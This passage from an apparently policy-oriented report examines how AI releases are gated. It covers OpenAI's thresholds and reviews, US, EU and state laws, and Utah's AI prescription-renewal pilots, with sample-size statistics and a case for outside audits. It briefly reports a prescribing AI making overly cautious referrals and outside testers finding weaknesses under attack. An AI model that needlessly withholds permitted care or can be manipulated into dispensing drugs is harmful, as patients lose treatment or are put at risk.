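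OpenAI publishes some thresholds, but they concern what a model can do. GPT-6 Astra reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company strengthened its protections in response and released the model. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considers its original framework, written mostly in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack autonomously. A company that rewrites its rules as its models reach the threshold gives outsiders less reason to rely on the next version, even though there may be good reasons to rewrite rules that old.

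The company's internal stages have become more like the gates in this report. For Astra, OpenAI introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation before wider use by staff, to test whether the model respects its instructions and limits. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, the company added a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. It also began writing *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough, with the evidence for each step. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, created under the 2023 framework, oversees such decisions.

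The evidence for Astra's release came mainly from attack tests and replayed work. None of the seven points in OpenAI's safety overview relies on a pilot with outside users. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists monitoring after release and experience with other deployed models among its sources of evidence, so data from one product can inform the decision about the next.

Other companies have also limited releases. On 30 September 2026, Google released its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, only to selected users. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) attributes the decision to safety. Anthropic published an attack success rate each time it expanded access to Claude for Chrome, which is more than OpenAI did when it opened dots to Plus subscribers.

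However, developers sometimes limit a release for reasons other than caution. The limit on dots, for example, was partly meant to save computing power. A limit set for that reason disappears when the cost of computing falls, whether or not anyone has answered the safety questions. Developers should therefore state the reason for each limit and what would have to change before they lift it.

### What governments require

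In the US, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell what a model has to do to pass.

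State laws are more open but let each company set its own bar. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. OpenAI (2026) published its governance framework partly to explain how it complies. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits from 2028.

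None of the three laws requires evidence from a pilot before a developer gives more people access. They also target catastrophes, which California defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The invented shopping agent could send thousands of private messages to strangers without meeting that definition. The laws probably wouldn't cover the agent's developer anyway if the developer rented its model from another company.

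The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating pilots. Under Article 60, a company that plans to sell certain high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring, can first test them on real people. It needs a test plan approved by a national authority and, in most cases, the participants' informed consent. The test can last six months, extendable once by up to six more, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. These are sensible rules for starting a pilot, but they set no maximum harm rate for a successful one, and the list of high-risk uses doesn't include shopping agents.

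### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has gone further than any of these by specifying case numbers in a staged rollout. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend a state rule for up to 12 months, with possible extensions, while a company tests an AI product. In October 2025, the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. The pilot opened to patients in January 2026.

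The patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system checks a national pharmacy database and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. The agent has a narrow scope. It covers about 190 medicines and may not change a dose, start a new treatment or renew a controlled drug.

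The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards.
3. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

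The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but gives no pass marks. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state must approve the move to phase two. The office also now requires a separate 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines.

That change fixes a weakness. If blood thinners made up 2% of renewals, the original 250 cases would have included only about five blood thinner renewals, far too few for a medicine that can cause dangerous bleeding. But the new rule counts prescriptions rather than patients, and Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many users return almost immediately for a second or third (*Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). Renewals for the same patient rely on much of the same medical history, so 250 prescriptions may provide less evidence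 than 250 patients would.

A similar pilot in Utah does have pass marks. Legion Health's AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines, and the Utah Department of Commerce requires the AI to reach more than 98% agreement with doctors on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

### The first results

Doctronic's results for the first five months came out in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor looked at the case. In total, at least one doctor agreed with 97% of the renewal recommendations.

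The 97% figure is too high because only the cases that went against the AI got a second opinion. Second doctors would probably have questioned some of the renewals in the 91% if they had reviewed those too. Neither figure would meet Legion's 98% mark, assuming the two pilots measure agreement the same way.

However, Utah has a good argument for not treating every disagreement as an error. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If two doctors differ on 9% of cases, a doctor would also fail a test that requires 98% agreement. It is better to grade disagreements by how much harm they could do, which Doctronic has also done. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy from about three months after the launch,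 rates the worst reported disagreements as "minor-to-moderate risk".

The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who judged the referral overly cautious 31% of the time. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The state, however, described overcaution as "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to its data sheet, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. If Doctronic does loosen the system, the state should start the count of 250 again, because the earlier cases came from a more cautious version.

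The status report also contains both kinds of evidence that this report compares. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but outside testers had found potential weaknesses under attack. The office concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevent the AI from dispensing controlled drugs. That is a fair reason to continue while a doctor approves every renewal, but a weaker reason to begin phase two, when a patient who lies to get a medicine could receive it before any doctor reviews the case.

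### What 250 cases can show

Suppose that one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous and that reviewing doctors recognise every dangerous one. The chance of finding at least one in the first 250 cases is

1 − 0.999^250 = 22%

The system would therefore get through phase one without a dangerous renewal about four times out of five. Over the first two phases, which total 1,250 cases, the chance of finding at least one rises to 71%. By the rule of three, 250 cases without a dangerous renewal would show only that the rate is below 1.2%, and 1,250 would show that it is below 0.24%, or about 1 in 400. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, doctors would have to review about 3,000 cases and find no dangerous renewals.

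Phase three is weaker still. If the system renewed 10,000 prescriptions a month and ten were dangerous, a 5% sample would have a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample would have a 65% chance. Also reviewing all complaints and hospital admissions would help, since dangerous renewals are more common among those cases.

Legion's pass marks have a different problem, which is that they apply to the observed rate of agreement and make no allowance for luck.

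| Pass mark | Disagreements allowed | True disagreement rate that a pass rules out | Chance that a system exactly at the mark passes | Disagreements to allow for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 98% of 250 | 4 | Above 3.6% | 44% | 1 |
| Over 99% of 1,000 | 9 | Above 1.6% | 46% | 4 |

A system with a true disagreement rate of 3%, rather than the 2% implied by the first mark, would still have a 13% chance of passing. The stricter limits in the last column would prevent this, but many good systems would then fail unless the state enlarged the sample.

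Phase one of the Utah scheme exposes patients to little extra risk because a doctor approves every renewal, and its 250 cases are enough to reveal common faults. But if the aim is to keep dangerous renewals below 1 in 1,000, 250 cases are too few to justify removing the doctor.

### Objections from doctors

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the state had made it. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members called on the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. It also said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. The state's AI policy office has since set up a working group with the board.

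A stronger criticism is that the state had little relevant evidence at the start. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, says Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch and was mostly "accepting the company's word on good faith". Doctronic's main evidence was its own scientists' study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases. But diagnosing a new illness is a different task from deciding whether an old prescription is still safe. Doctronic could have first run a silent trial on past renewal requests, without exposing any patients to the AI's decisions.

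Utah seems to have learned from some of this. In newer pilots, where an AI can start a treatment such as an acne cream, two independent doctors must approve every prescription at first. To advance, the AI needs at least 95% agreement and must never miss a rule that requires it to stop. A severe adverse event automatically returns the pilot to full review by doctors. The office also plans to send new proposals to outside evaluators. Healthcare Dive's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026) reports three further approvals in October.

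The table compares the main gatekeepers.

| Gatekeeper | Threshold published beforehand | Evidence required | Concerns wider access? | Who outside can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for new models | Capability levels | Model tests and a safety case | Yes, from research to staff to release | Mostly limited to what OpenAI publishes |
| US federal framework | None made public | Early access to the model | Yes, at release | The government, but not the public |
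| California and New York | Each company writes its own | A safety framework and incident reports | No | State officials |
| Illinois | Each company writes its own | The same, plus yearly audits | No | Auditors, from 2028 |
| EU real-world testing | No pass mark | An approved test plan | Only entry to the pilot | National authorities |
| Utah, Doctronic | Case numbers but no pass mark | Doctors' reviews and monthly reports | Yes | The state, which has begun an independent review |
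| Utah, Legion | 98%, then 99% agreement | Doctors' reviews and monthly reports | Yes | The state |

### When the developer judges its own gate

A developer that sets, runs and judges its own gate can favour a pass in many ways without anyone lying. For example, it can hire weak attack testers or record a wrong order as the customer's mistake. Doctronic's early figures came from its own doctors, who may be honest but work for a company that wants to reach phase two.

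Outside judges have interests too. Utah's office must by law foster innovation as well as protect the public. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes AI in medicine, told Perrone that opposition to medical AI comes mainly from health workers' economic fears. Nobody involved is entirely neutral, so making a judge's decisions easy to check seems more useful than searching for a judge with no stake in them.

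Publishing forecasts is one way to do this, but the developer has to register them before the release. OpenAI did not do that with its main forecasts for GPT-5.4. If the shopping agent's developer predicted 50 wrong orders in the next stage and there were 200, people would know to trust its next forecast less.

A small outside audit can check whether the developer counted honestly. Suppose the pilot ends with 70 recorded wrong orders, against a limit of 83, and the developer has dismissed another 400 complaints as not the agent's fault. If at least 14 of those were really wrong orders, the pilot should have failed. An auditor who rechecked 80 of the 400 at random and found none wrongly dismissed could be over 95% confident that there were fewer than 14. The auditor would need the original records, because summaries would repeat any mistakes the developer had made.

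Shared data would let more people check the evidence, although public chat records are only good enough to spot large problems. At a minimum, the developer could publish how many active users, actions and harms of each type there were at every gate, since these totals reveal nothing about individual users.

Companies have three main objections to outside checks. The first is that waiting for an auditor may cause a company to lose ground to one that doesn't wait. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters of "an incredible feeling of urgency" to prepare for similar systems developed elsewhere. This is a good argument against reviews with no deadline, but an auditor can work during the 28-day pilot and check a sample of complaints within a few days of its end.

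A better objection is that some details need to stay secret. Publishing a successful attack before fixing it would help criminals, and a detailed test set loses its value once developers can train on it. Neither is a reason to hide the pass mark or the number of attempts. The developer could give the full tests to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the totals.

The objection about expertise is partly right, because the developer's engineers know the agent best and qualified outsiders are scarce. In its slides, Utah asks the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals, a lot of work for an advisory board of practising doctors. Yet knowing how an agent works doesn't qualify anyone to decide how many misdirected medical letters the public should tolerate. The engineers could design and run the tests while people outside the company set the limits on harm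 and check the counts. Barez worries that companies will capture the outside evaluators, so the developer should not be able to choose a new auditor after a bad report. An industry fund or a regulator could appoint the auditor for several gates at a time.
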